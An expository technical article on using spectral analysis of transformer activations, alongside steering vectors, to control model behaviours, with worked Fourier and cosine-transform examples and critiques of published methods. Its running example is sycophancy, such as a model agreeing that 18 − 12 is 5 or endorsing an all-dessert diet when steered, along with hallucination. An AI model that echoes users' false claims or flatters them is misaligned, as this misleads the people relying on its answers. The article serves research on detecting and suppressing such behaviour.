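# Frequency and Spectral Analysis of Transformer Activations for Controlling Model Behavior

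## Transformer activations as signals, and what steering does to them

Large language models are neural networks that continue text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and almost all current ones are transformers. A transformer assigns each token a long list of numbers and revises those lists through a few dozen successive layers before it predicts the next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Because activations come in order, one list per token, we can treat them as a signal, like a sound recording. Parts of the signal change slowly and parts change quickly, and a Fourier transform splits it into waves of different frequencies.

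Developers would like to stop language models from stating fluent falsehoods (hallucination) and telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), among other unwanted behaviors. One established remedy is linear steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, or removes one, while the model runs. Filtering might be another, much as an audio engineer removes mains hum from a recording by cutting the narrow band of frequencies it occupies, leaving the voices intact. But it is unclear whether any unwanted behavior occupies such a band, or even what "frequency" would mean here, because the literature uses "frequency" and "spectrum" for at least five different things.

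### The residual stream and the activation matrix

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel in which each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back. Each layer does this twice, first with an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and then with a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. After any layer, the residual stream therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all updates so far. A later layer can undo an earlier update only by adding its opposite.

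Each transformer layer has many attention heads running in parallel. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. The weights sum to 1, and the head's update is a linear transformation of the weighted average of those tokens' vectors. A mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, because those tokens are not yet available when the model generates text from left to right. For T tokens, the weights form a T × T matrix, which also defines a graph with tokens as nodes and attention weights as edge strengths.

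Stacking one layer's residual-stream vectors in token order, as Chachamovits (2026) does in *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention*, gives the activation matrix H, which has T rows (one per position) and d columns (one per dimension). Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and d = 4,096, according to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), so a 1,000-token conversation yields an H of about 4.1 million numbers at each layer.

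Each row of H holds the model's state at one token, so each column holds the values of one coordinate from the first token to the last, which makes it a signal in the engineering sense. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so a concept may lie along any direction in the d-dimensional space. The coordinate along a chosen unit vector v, given at token t by zₜ = v·hₜ, is therefore usually a more useful signal than a single column.

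### Steering with a fixed direction

Suppose a model answers 6 when asked for 18 − 12, but answers 5 when a user says the answer is 5 and asks what the model thinks. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) calls this sycophantic agreement, which means echoing a false claim despite demonstrably having the right answer. If the reply also calls the user brilliant, the paper labels it sycophantic praise as well, and treats that as a separate behavior.

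To find a direction for sycophantic agreement, they record residual-stream vectors at the end of sentences in replies that show the behavior and in replies that do not. They average each group and subtract one mean from the other. The difference is the steering vector v. Steering by addition then replaces the residual-stream vector h, at a chosen layer, with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α produces more of the behavior and a negative α less. Steering by projection instead deletes whatever part of h lies along v. With v scaled to length 1, the new vector is

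h − (v·h)v.

A two-dimensional example shows how addition and projection differ. Let the activation be h = (3, 4) and the direction be v = (1, 0). Addition with α = −2 gives (1, 4), and projection gives (0, 4). If h is (−1, 4) instead, addition gives (−3, 4) and projection again gives (0, 4). Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas projection removes whatever component each activation has along v. Projection can also remove several directions at once. Vennemeyer and colleagues compute a vector from each of nine datasets, build a set of perpendicular directions that spans them, and remove the whole subspace.

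In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) derived a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs and used the result to steer sycophancy and other behaviors. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 (multiplier 2) and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted (multiplier −2).

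These methods intervene at different token positions, which matters when activations are treated as signals. Turner and colleagues add their vector at a subset of positions, while Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the user's prompt. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) adds a sycophancy vector only at the final token of each generation step, because this worked better than adding it to all prompt tokens and all tokens of the sequence. When α is the same at every token, addition raises the signal zₜ by a constant, and projection sets it to zero. Unlike a frequency filter, neither operation distinguishes slow changes in zₜ from rapid ones.

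### Frequency over token positions

Take any signal of T numbers, x₀ to the last, one per token. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites it as a sum of waves. The weight on wave number k is

Xₖ = (1/T) · Σ xₜ · e^(−2πikt/T), with the sum running over all tokens t.

The formula multiplies the signal, token by token, by a wave that completes k cycles over the text, then adds up the products. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so Xₖ is generally a complex number that encodes both the wave's size and its starting point. Many definitions omit the factor 1/T, which changes only the scale. Wave k has a frequency of k/T cycles per token and a period of T/k tokens per cycle.

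Wave 0 is constant, and its weight X₀ is the mean of the signal. Engineers call this zero-frequency component the DC term. The fastest wave that fits on a grid of tokens alternates between +1 and −1, with a period of two tokens. For a real-valued signal, wave numbers beyond T/2 mirror the lower ones and add no new information, as the interactive tutorial *Digging Deeper* shows for a signal of eight points.

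A filter keeps the weights on some waves, sets the rest to zero, and transforms the result back into a signal. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves, which smooths the signal. A high-pass filter keeps the fast ones, which shows how each value differs from those around it. A band-pass filter keeps a range in between. To filter the activation matrix H, the same filter is applied to each of its d columns.

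### Eight tokens by hand

Let a signal over eight tokens consist of a constant 2 plus an alternation of +1 and −1:

3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1.

The weight at zero frequency is the mean, X₀ = 16/8 = 2. For wave 4, the exponential reduces to +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, which gives X₄ = (3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1)/8 = 1. For wave 2, which has a period of four tokens, the cosine runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and picks out 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = 0, and the sine gives zero too. The remaining weights also vanish. The full spectrum is

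2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

A low-pass filter that drops wave 4 returns 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. A high-pass filter that drops wave 0 returns +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1. The two outputs add up to the original signal, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. Their power also adds up, since the average square of the signal is 5, with 4 from the constant and 1 from the alternation. If the eight numbers were coordinates along a sycophancy direction, the high-pass filter would have removed a constant tendency to agree and left the alternation around it.

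Real signals are less tidy. In *DFT*, a lecture handout for engineering students, Yagle (2005) works through the four values 24, 8, 12, 16. Their spectrum consists of a mean of 15, a wave of period four with amplitude 7.2, and a wave of period two with amplitude 3. All three components are nonzero, so a filter that removed any of them would discard part of the signal.

### The cosine transform, and how long a period is

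The DFT has a quirk that matters for text. It treats the signal as one cycle of an endless repetition, so that the last token borders on the first. MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025), a course handout, illustrates the problem with a ramp of eight values: repetition turns a steady climb into a climb with a cliff at the end, and the cliff needs high frequencies which the ramp itself did not contain. An activation that drifts upward over a conversation is a ramp of this sort. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) in effect mirrors the signal at its end rather than jumping back to the start. It uses only cosines,

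fₖ = Σ xₜ · cos(πk(t + ½)/T),

and its weights are ordinary real numbers. For the ramp 0, 1, 2, …, 7, the slowest non-constant wave holds 65 percent of the variation under the DFT and 99 percent under the DCT.

The DFT can also work better than the DCT. The alternation in the example signal falls exactly on one DFT frequency, but the DCT spreads it over indices 1, 3, 5 and 7, with about four fifths of its power at 7. A DCT low-pass filter that keeps indices 0 to 3 therefore returns 2.5 at the first token and 1.5 at the last, instead of the correct value of 2. Some of the apparent structure in a filter's output near the edges of a text is thus an artifact of the transform.

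Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) applied the DCT to transformer activations in *Language Through a Prism*. They used BERT, an older model that reads a whole passage at once. They split the spectrum of each coordinate over 512 tokens into five bands and matched the bands to units of language, from the word to the document.

Tamkin and colleagues define their bands by DCT index, but the periods they give in tokens are too short by a factor of four. By the formula above, the cosine with index k completes k/2 cycles over the input, so its period is 2T/k tokens. For index 8, that is 1,024/8 = 128 tokens, whereas they give 32. Their fastest band would have periods of one to two tokens, but the shortest possible period on a token grid is two. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the filters depend only on the indices, but it does change what a phrase like "word-level frequency" refers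 to.

| Band | DCT indices | Unit of language in Tamkin and colleagues | Period by the formula, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | Word | 2 to 8 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | Clause | 8 to 30 |
| Mid | 9–33 | Sentence | 31 to 114 |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | Paragraph | 128 to 512 |
| Low | 0–1 | Document | 1,024 and longer, or constant |

A DFT or DCT filter uses the entire sequence, including the tokens after the one whose activation it changes. This works in BERT, which reads a passage all at once, but a chat model in the middle of a reply has not yet generated the later tokens. A filter applied during generation therefore has to be causal, which means that its output at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones.

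### Five meanings of one word

The discussion above concerns variation from token to token. Other researchers use the same terms for something else, and readers often can't tell from a paper's title which meaning is intended.

| Axis | What supplies the order | What one component is |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | The text, first token to last | A wave along the text |
| Layers | The depth of the network, for one token | A wave or pulse through the layers |
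| Attention graph | How sharply a pattern differs between linked tokens | A pattern over the tokens |
| Singular values of a matrix | The strength of each direction | A direction, with no wave involved |
| Value of a number | The integers 0, 1, 2, 3, … | A feature that recurs every so many integers |

*The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) applies a Fourier low-pass filter to a model's hidden states along the token axis, then pools them into one vector to classify a speaker's intent in a noisy conversation. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) applies wavelets, which are short pulses of adjustable width, across layers. It takes a word used literally in one sentence and metaphorically in a matched one, follows the word's residual stream from the first layer to the last, and analyzes the successive updates. Because the calculation uses only one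 token, it can't measure how quickly activations change along the text.

Singular values come from a standard factorization that breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by strength. Barez and colleagues report one use of them, work by Sharma and colleagues which found that a model's factual associations flow mainly through the strongest singular directions of certain late-layer weight matrices. A weight matrix is the same for every text and has no tokens in it. As for numbers, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studies how models represent them through features that repeat with the number's value, for instance every ten, so that 13, 23 and 33 share a component wherever in a sentence they stand. (The same paper also uses "frequency" in the everyday sense of how often a number occurs in the training data.)

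The eight-token example shows why a finding on one axis does not transfer to another. Reordering its values as 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 does not change the singular value of the signal as a single-column matrix, because singular values do not depend on row order. Along the text, however, the reordering removes the fast alternation and puts 85 percent of the variation in the slowest wave. If the values instead keep their original order, but odd-numbered tokens attend only to odd-numbered tokens and even-numbered tokens only to even-numbered ones, then every pair of linked tokens has equal values. The signal is then perfectly smooth on the attention graph, even though it changes as fast as possible along the text.

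Some orders are not worth transforming because they are arbitrary. Chachamovits points out that a token's index in the vocabulary is an arbitrary label, so a Fourier transform over vocabulary indices has no semantic meaning by itself. A transform along a row of H has much the same problem, because shuffling the d coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would change the "spectrum" without changing the model's behavior.

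Even careful work can justify a filter on one axis with arguments about another. *The Hidden States Cookbook* motivates its filter by spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency patterns first. That theory describes how a network's output changes with its input, which isn't covered by any of the five rows in the table. The paper also groups together earlier studies that filtered representations, inputs and weights, as evidence that low frequencies carry meaning and high frequencies are often noise. A low-pass filter over tokens may well help with noisy conversations, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments on the token axis.

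### Whether a behavior is a component

A behavior is separable here if removing some component of the activations removes the behavior and leaves the model's other abilities largely intact. There is evidence that sycophancy is separable when the component is a direction. In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that adding the vector for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers. Of the other behaviors they tracked (praise, and agreement with users who are right), the most affected changed by 1.0 point.

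When frequency is measured over token positions, a behavior is separable only if its trace in the activations stays within a frequency band that the rest of the model's computation doesn't need. Whether it does depends on how the behavior unfolds across tokens. If sycophancy is a constant shift throughout the reply, it belongs to the zero-frequency component. If it is decided at a single token, its trace is a spike, and the DFT of a spike has equal magnitude at every frequency, so no band-pass filter could isolate it.

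The usual steering vectors cannot show which picture is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues measure theirs at the end of a sentence, and Panickssery and colleagues at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A single position carries no information about how quickly activations change from token to token. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) examines sycophancy directions, one of which comes from an average over all the tokens of the response. But an average is the zero-frequency component, so it removes any variation within the response.

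Runaway repetition is perhaps the behavior most likely to occupy a narrow frequency band, because a model stuck in a loop produces periodic text. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) comes close to targeting such a band. It compares contributions to the residual stream token by token during generation to find signs of repetition, then dampens selected coordinates at one layer with a fixed mask. The method uses variation over time to choose which coordinates to suppress, but the mask dampens all frequencies within a coordinate equally.

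Some behaviors may not be compact components on any axis. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the part of a network that builds up its refusal direction, then recovered 94 percent of the lost refusal signal by restoring the single coordinate along that direction. They ran a different test for sycophancy, replacing one coordinate in a model under sycophantic instructions with its value under the opposite instructions. This explained less than a third of the change in behavior.

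Detecting a behavior in the activations is easier than controlling it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) studies models that give in when a user pushes back. It cites work by Genadi and colleagues in which simple classifiers detected sycophancy throughout the network, but steering worked only through a few attention heads in the middle layers. The same can be true of frequencies. Even if a classifier detects sycophancy in the slow part of H, a model without that part might still agree that 18 − 12 is 5, or might no longer be able to subtract.

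## What a token-position filter can remove that a fixed vector cannot

A frequency filter acts on the activation matrix H along token positions, while a steering vector acts along feature dimensions. Most differences between the two methods follow from this. The argument is elementary algebra, not a published finding.

### Mixing tokens and mixing dimensions

Multiplying H on the left by a T × T matrix F gives FH, which replaces each token's vector (a row of H) with a weighted sum of the original rows. All DFT and DCT filters have this form, so they move information between tokens and apply the same weights to all d dimensions. Multiplying H on the right by a d × d matrix mixes its columns. For example, projection removes the component along a unit vector v from every row, giving H(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. Projection applies the same matrix to each row separately, so its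 result at one token doesn't depend on the other tokens.

Adding αv at every position gives H + α1vᵀ, where 1 is a column of T ones. The added term is constant across positions, so in a DFT over positions it shifts the zero-frequency component by αv and leaves every other frequency unchanged. Projecting out v removes the component along v at every frequency.

When a behavior and some useful content lie along the same direction but vary at different speeds across token positions, a filter can remove one and keep the other. Projection deletes both, and addition shifts their sum by a constant. However, a filter applied to all of H cannot separate two signals that vary at the same speed, even when they lie along perpendicular directions and projection could easily separate them.

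The two operations can also be combined. Let B be a filter that keeps only the band to be removed. Then

H − BHvvᵀ

reads off the signal zₜ = v·hₜ, extracts the unwanted band from it, and subtracts only that band along v. If B keeps everything, this is ordinary projection. If B keeps only the mean, it is steering by addition, with α equal to minus the text's own average along v.

Four tokens are enough to compare the operations. The signal along v alternates from token to token, and a feature along a perpendicular direction w fires only on the first token. Both filters remove the highest-frequency component.

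| Operation | Signal along v | Signal along w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Addition, α = −2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Projection | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Filter on all dimensions | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 1, −1, 1 |
| Filter along v only | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

Applying the filter to all dimensions flattens the alternation along v, but it also makes the activation along w nonzero at three tokens where the feature never fired. Restricting the filter to v avoids this side effect.

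The zero-frequency result holds only when the same vector is added at every position, and only at the layer where it is added. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses "constant steering", which adds one vector at every generation step. This addition is constant over the reply, but over the prompt and reply together it is a step, which contains many frequencies. Chachamovits points out that attention is not a fixed filter, because its weights depend on content. A constant vector added at layer 13 can therefore cause changes of any frequency at layer 14.

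Mixing tokens can also supply information that no fixed vector carries. *Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) modifies queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine the attention weights, by adding to each one a multiple of its difference from the previous token's. This amplifies fast changes. A one-layer model trained this way scored 83.4 percent on a recall task, against 1.2 percent for a standard one-layer model. The task requires matching a token together with its predecessor, which normally takes two layers. However, Maitra trained the model with the filter in place. Inserting a filter into a finished model gives the later layers inputs they were not trained on.

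### How much overlap is too much

Along v, write the signal as zₜ = bₜ + cₜ, where b is the behavior's contribution and c is everything else. Let S_b and S_c be their power spectra, meaning the average power of each at every frequency. If b and c are uncorrelated, the best linear estimate of b multiplies each wave of z by the Wiener gain, a standard result in signal processing:

G = S_b / (S_b + S_c).

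Estimating b as Gz leaves an error of (1 − G)²S_b from missed behavior plus G²S_c from content mistaken for behavior. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives G = S_b/(S_b + S_c), and the minimum error is S_bS_c/(S_b + S_c). Subtracting the estimate from z leaves the same total error, which consists of the behavior that remains and the content that was removed with the rest.

So a behavior is separable by frequency if G is close to 1 or close to 0 wherever the power is appreciable. If G is about the same at all frequencies, the filter only scales the whole signal. Two invented cases, each with a slow and a fast band and the same total power, show how much this matters.

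| Case | Behavior power, slow and fast | Content power, slow and fast | Gain G, slow and fast | Behavior left | Content lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little overlap | 1 and 9 | 99 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.90 | 11% | 0.8% |
| Much overlap | 9 and 1 | 90 and 10 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 83% | 0.8% |

For the same loss of content, the filter removes 89 percent of the behavior's power in the first case and 17 percent in the second. In the second case, removing the slow band entirely would eliminate 90 percent of the behavior, but also 90 percent of the content.

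Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) use the same gain in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, but over directions. They work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and compare truthful and hallucinated captions of the same picture. For each caption they average the hidden states over all tokens, so only the zero-frequency component enters the calculation. They then shrink each direction according to its ratio of truthful to hallucination-related variance. This correction is a multiplication from the right, and they build it into the model's weights. They identify the assumption that the two components are uncorrelated as the formula's weak point, and also give a version that includes the cross-terms. The assumption seems even less safe for sycophancy, because sycophancy arises specifically when the text contains a user's opinion.

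Applying the condition over token positions requires S_b and S_c. There is some evidence about S_c. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measures the autocorrelation of activations in five open language models, which is the average dot product between activations a given number of tokens apart. Its Fourier transform is the power spectrum, so correlations that fade slowly with distance correspond to power at low frequencies. The paper finds that correlations fade more slowly in deeper layers. At long distances they level off at a plateau, which comes from each text's own mean activation and also rises with depth.

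Deep layers therefore hold a lot of content at and near zero frequency. If sycophancy stays constant throughout a reply, it is at zero frequency, along with everything else that stays constant, presumably including the topic. A high-pass filter on all of H would remove both the sycophancy and the topic. Adding a fixed vector shifts the mean by the same amount in every text, which preserves the differences between texts. The fixed vector is therefore the better tool for a constant behavior, while a filter is more useful against behaviors that vary within a reply.

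Directions and frequencies aren't independent, so projecting out a direction whose activation changes slowly across tokens already acts partly as a high-pass filter. Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, to find features that stay active over many consecutive tokens. Projecting out one of these features while it was active lowered the autocorrelation by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the model. Removing a short-lived feature lowered it by less than 1 percent.

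Removing the fast band can hurt a model's performance. The evidence comes from vision-language models, which receive an image as a grid of tokens, so frequency here means how quickly activations change across the grid. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) applied a low-pass filter to the image tokens' hidden states in a few layers at a time, removing only the frequencies above 90 percent of the maximum. In models that process image and text tokens in one sequence, performance fell most on reading text and charts, and much less on general knowledge questions.

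*Beyond Attention Imbalance* (Lu, Suo and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes objects that are not in the picture. In attention heads that respond strongly to the image, it applied a DCT over the grid of image tokens. It strengthened the high frequencies in the values (the vectors that attention averages) and weakened them in the attention scores, then restored the original overall magnitude. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the hallucination rate on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, fell from 30.5 to 25.0 percent. On CHAIR, a captioning benchmark, the sentence-level rate fell only from 48.1 to 47.5 percent, and it rose slightly in a second model, Shikra.

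This is evidence that reshaping a spectrum inside a generating model can reduce hallucination, but it doesn't identify which frequency band matters. Changing only the values brought the AMBER rate to 25.5 percent, and changing only the scores brought it to 25.25 percent, so two opposite spectral changes in different matrices each produced nearly the full effect. Images are also an easier case than text in one respect, because the entire grid is available before the model writes its first word.

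### Single tokens and sudden onsets

Suppose a feature fires with strength A at token s and nowhere else. The sum in the DFT then has a single term, and

Xₖ = (A/T) · e^(−2πiks/T),

which has magnitude A/T for every k. The position s affects only the phases. A band that contains a tenth of the waves contains a tenth of the feature's power, whichever tenth it is. Removing the band lowers the spike by 10 percent and scatters ripples over the rest of the text.

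Real activations contain events of this kind. *Energy-Gated Attention* (2026) shows a wavelet picture of a small model's activations on a line from *Hamlet*, where content words such as "question" and "suffer" stand out at every scale. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that fast-changing features are active at nouns more often than slow ones are, so much of the fast variation in H may simply come from the individual words.

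A low-pass filter can still shrink a spike by discarding nearly all frequencies. If it keeps the slowest tenth of the waves, a tenth of the spike's height remains, but every other single-token event along the filtered directions shrinks just as much. That may be acceptable when the signal along v contains little else of use. Otherwise it makes more sense to locate the spike and project out v at that token, as sound engineers do when they repair a click in a recording only where it occurs.

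Behaviors that begin partway through a text raise another difficulty. Take a signal that switches on at the fifth of eight tokens:

0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

A low-pass filter that keeps only the mean and the slowest wave returns

0.25, −0.10, −0.10, 0.25, 0.75, 1.10, 1.10, 0.75.

The fourth token now has a value of 0.25, although the behavior hasn't started yet. The first token does too, because the DFT treats the last token as adjacent to the first. Subtracting this output as an estimate of the behavior would push the model away from agreeing before there was anything to agree with, and would leave a quarter of the behavior at the fifth token.

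### Filtering while the model writes

The value of 0.25 at the fourth token depends on tokens five to eight, which a model generating a reply has not yet written at that point. *Caracal* (2026) explains that this dependence has mostly limited spectral models to reading whole passages or fixed chunks, because a plain transform would have to be recomputed for each prefix of the text to give a correct output for every token.

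A whole-text filter also conflicts with the caching that makes transformer generation efficient. The model stores the keys and values it has computed for earlier tokens and does not update them. Suppose a filter keeps only the mean of a signal. After the values 3, 1, 3, 1, it outputs 2 at all four positions. If the next value is 7, the mean becomes 3, so the output at all five positions should now be 3. But the keys and values that later layers cached for the first four tokens were computed from the old output. One can either recompute the whole text at every step, which takes much more computation, or keep the outdated cache and accept that the result differs from filtering the whole text.

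Zeroing the high-index waves does not stop later tokens from affecting earlier ones, because a wave's index represents frequency rather than time. The filter in the eight-token example discarded all but the lowest frequencies, and later tokens still leaked into earlier ones. *From Pixels and Words to Waves* (2025), which describes a vision-language model built on Fourier transforms, suggests this zeroing to make the output depend only on past tokens. It also suggests a transform over a sliding window of recent tokens, which does work if one uses only the output at the newest token. *Caracal* has a neater method for filters that are already causal. It pads the sequence with zeros before the transform and cuts off the excess afterwards, which gives the exact causal result for all tokens in one pass.

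The simplest causal low-pass filter is the exponential average,

yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·hₜ,

which needs only the previous output and the new activation. It passes a constant unchanged and multiplies the fastest alternation by (1 − a)/(1 + a). With a = 0.9, that is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 percent, so an alternating 3, 1, 3, 1 settles to about 2.05, 1.95, 2.05, 1.95. *Frequency Matching in Spiking Neural Networks for mmWave Sensing* (2026), a paper from radar engineering, derives the frequency at which such a filter halves a wave's power. For a = 0.9 the formula gives a period of about 60 tokens, so the filter already weakens waves as long as a paragraph.

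To remove the slow part of a behavior during generation, one would replace hₜ with hₜ − (v·yₜ)v. This is a causal form of the combined operation, but it acts with a delay. Suppose the average starts at zero and the behavior switches on at full strength. With a = 0.9, the correction removes 10 percent of the behavior at the first token, half by the seventh and 90 percent by the twenty-second, whereas projection removes all of it immediately. A smaller a reacts faster but separates less well. With a = 0.5, the correction reaches 90 percent by the fourth token, but the average passes a third of the fastest alternation. If the first few words determine whether a model agrees with the user, a slow filter takes effect mostly after that point.

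### FourierQK and the missing future

Leakage can also make a spectral method look far better than it is. *FourierQK* (Zeris, 2026) reports that filtering queries and keys lowers validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, by 79 percent. The loss falls from 1.474 with standard attention to 0.309 with four learned frequencies. The experiments use small six-layer models that predict Shakespeare one character at a time, in windows of 256 characters.

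The transform is not causal. It runs a symmetric kernel over the entire window, which mixes later characters into every query and key. The attention mask comes after the filter and can't remove those characters from a position's own query, so the input contains information about the next character, which the model is supposed to predict.

Zeris tests for leakage by scoring the models on shuffled text and takes a large rise in loss as a sign that a model relies on word order. But a model that reads ahead in ordered text may also do badly on shuffled text, so the test can't rule out leakage. Other results in the paper are stronger evidence on this question. The four-frequency model's loss of 0.309 came from code with a scaling error. Fixing the error lowers the loss to 0.019, which Zeris attributes mainly to leakage. Zeris keeps 0.309 as the main result on the grounds that the error had limited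 the leak, though the transform was equally non-causal in both versions. Zeris also tried three causal filter designs, which had losses between 1.512 and 1.540, all slightly worse than standard attention.

A companion paper on filter shape, also titled *FourierQK* (2026), acknowledges that the method can't be used to generate text token by token and recommends it for models like BERT. It also proposes that leakage grows with the share of the spectrum a filter covers. On the shuffling test, loss rises by 4.49 for a filter covering 1.6 percent of the spectrum and by 0.93 for one covering 74 percent. The four-frequency filter doesn't fit this pattern, since it covers about 15 percent but its loss rises by only 0.38.

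One of the companion paper's results concerns the zero-frequency component. When Zeris kept only the mean of the queries and keys, the loss rose to 2.017, well above that of standard attention. If all positions share the same query and key, all scores are equal, so attention can only average the earlier tokens equally. None of this supports filtering as a way to control a model while it is writing a reply.

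### Artifacts that look like findings

Sharp cutoffs cause ringing. In the eight-token example, the filtered signal overshot to 1.10 and undershot to −0.10 around a clean step. Keeping more waves narrows the ripples next to the jump but does not remove the overshoot. A gradual cutoff reduces ringing but selects the band less exactly. If oscillations appear near the start of a behavior, repeating the analysis with a different filter can help show whether the filter caused them.

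Short texts have coarse spectra. A 20-token reply has waves only at periods of 20, 10, 6.7, 5 tokens and so on. A band covering periods from 30 to 100 tokens is therefore empty, though variation that slow can leak into the mean. If bands are defined by wave number instead, the same band covers different periods in different texts. Wave 8 has a period of 64 tokens in a 512-token text but 8 tokens in a 64-token text. Comparisons across replies of different lengths therefore have to define bands by period.

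Chat models receive special marker tokens between the user's turn and the reply, and activations may jump there. A filter that runs across this boundary mixes activations from the user's turn into its output during the reply. Ten tokens into the reply, an exponential average with a = 0.9 still draws 35 percent of its weight from before the boundary. This is a serious confound in a study of sycophancy, because the user's turn contains the opinion at issue. Restarting the filter at the reply removes the confound, but the filter then starts the reply with no history.

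The largest artifact comes from massive activations, extremely large values that transformers produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they cause a single direction to hold 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance of the residual stream in middle layers. A massive activation at one token is a spike, so it adds the same amount to every frequency. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a spike of height 500 adds 0.5 to the weight of each frequency. A steady sine wave of height 1 across the whole text also has a weight of 0.5, so the spike can hide it completely.

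Filtering also spreads the spike to later tokens. An exponential average that starts from the first token's activation still contains 1 percent of it 44 tokens later, and 1 percent of a massive activation may be larger than an ordinary activation. Delisle and Tan cite work by Yu and colleagues in which removing individual weights that generate massive activations severely degraded language models. A filter that flattens the first token's activation could do similar harm, and an experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the model depends on the frequency band the filter removed.

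Leaving out the first token works for some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share remains at 99.7 percent because massive activations also occur at other positions. For sparse autoencoders, Delisle and Tan project out the dominant direction, train on the rest, and add the direction back afterwards. The same approach should work for a frequency filter. Multiplying from the right would remove the dominant direction, and multiplying from the left would filter the rest, after which the direction could be added back unchanged.

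## Whether attention is itself a low-pass filter

An attention head mixes tokens as a token-position filter does, with its attention matrix A in place of the filter matrix F. Its outputs are weighted averages, and averaging usually smooths. If every layer smoothed the signal, deep layers would contain little fast variation, and a filter placed there would have little to remove. Researchers call this loss of differences between tokens oversmoothing, and a 2022 theorem appears to show that it is unavoidable.

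### The theorem and its proof

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, studied vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. They split a signal into its zero-frequency component and everything else. An operation counts as a low-pass filter if applying it again and again drives the ratio

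size of everything else / size of the zero-frequency component

to zero. Their theorem is that every attention matrix produced by softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1, is a low-pass filter in this sense.

The proof needs only two properties of A. Its rows sum to 1, so a constant signal passes through unchanged, and its entries are all positive, so every new value is a mixture of all the old ones. For such a matrix, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that the constant pattern has eigenvalue 1 and that all other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a pattern whose shape it preserves, so repeated multiplication by A shrinks everything except the constant.

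Suppose each of three tokens gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others. The signal 5, 0, 1 becomes 3.2, 1.2, 1.6 after one application and 2.48, 1.68, 1.84 after two, and it approaches 2, 2, 2. The mean stays at 2, while each deviation from it shrinks to 40 percent of its size at every step. (A signal with a mean of exactly zero is an exception to the theorem, because it has no constant part to take over.)

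A transformer computes a new attention matrix at every layer. Wang and colleagues account for this by showing that a product of such matrices is another matrix of the same kind. Strictly, their argument covers only one stack of layers repeated forever. For an endless series of different matrices, the attention weights must also stay above a fixed minimum. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) derived such a minimum from bounds on the model's parameters in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*.

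The theorem describes the limit of applying attention many times, but a single application can increase the non-constant part of a signal. For example, if the signal is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second token attends almost entirely to the first while the others attend to themselves, the result is close to 1, 1, 0, 0. The squared size of the non-constant part rises from 0.75 to about 1. Wang and colleagues also bound the effect of one layer, but their bound guarantees shrinkage only if the value matrix, which transforms the vectors before attention averages them, scales them by a small enough factor. A factor below 1/√T, where T is the number of tokens, always suffices. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.03.

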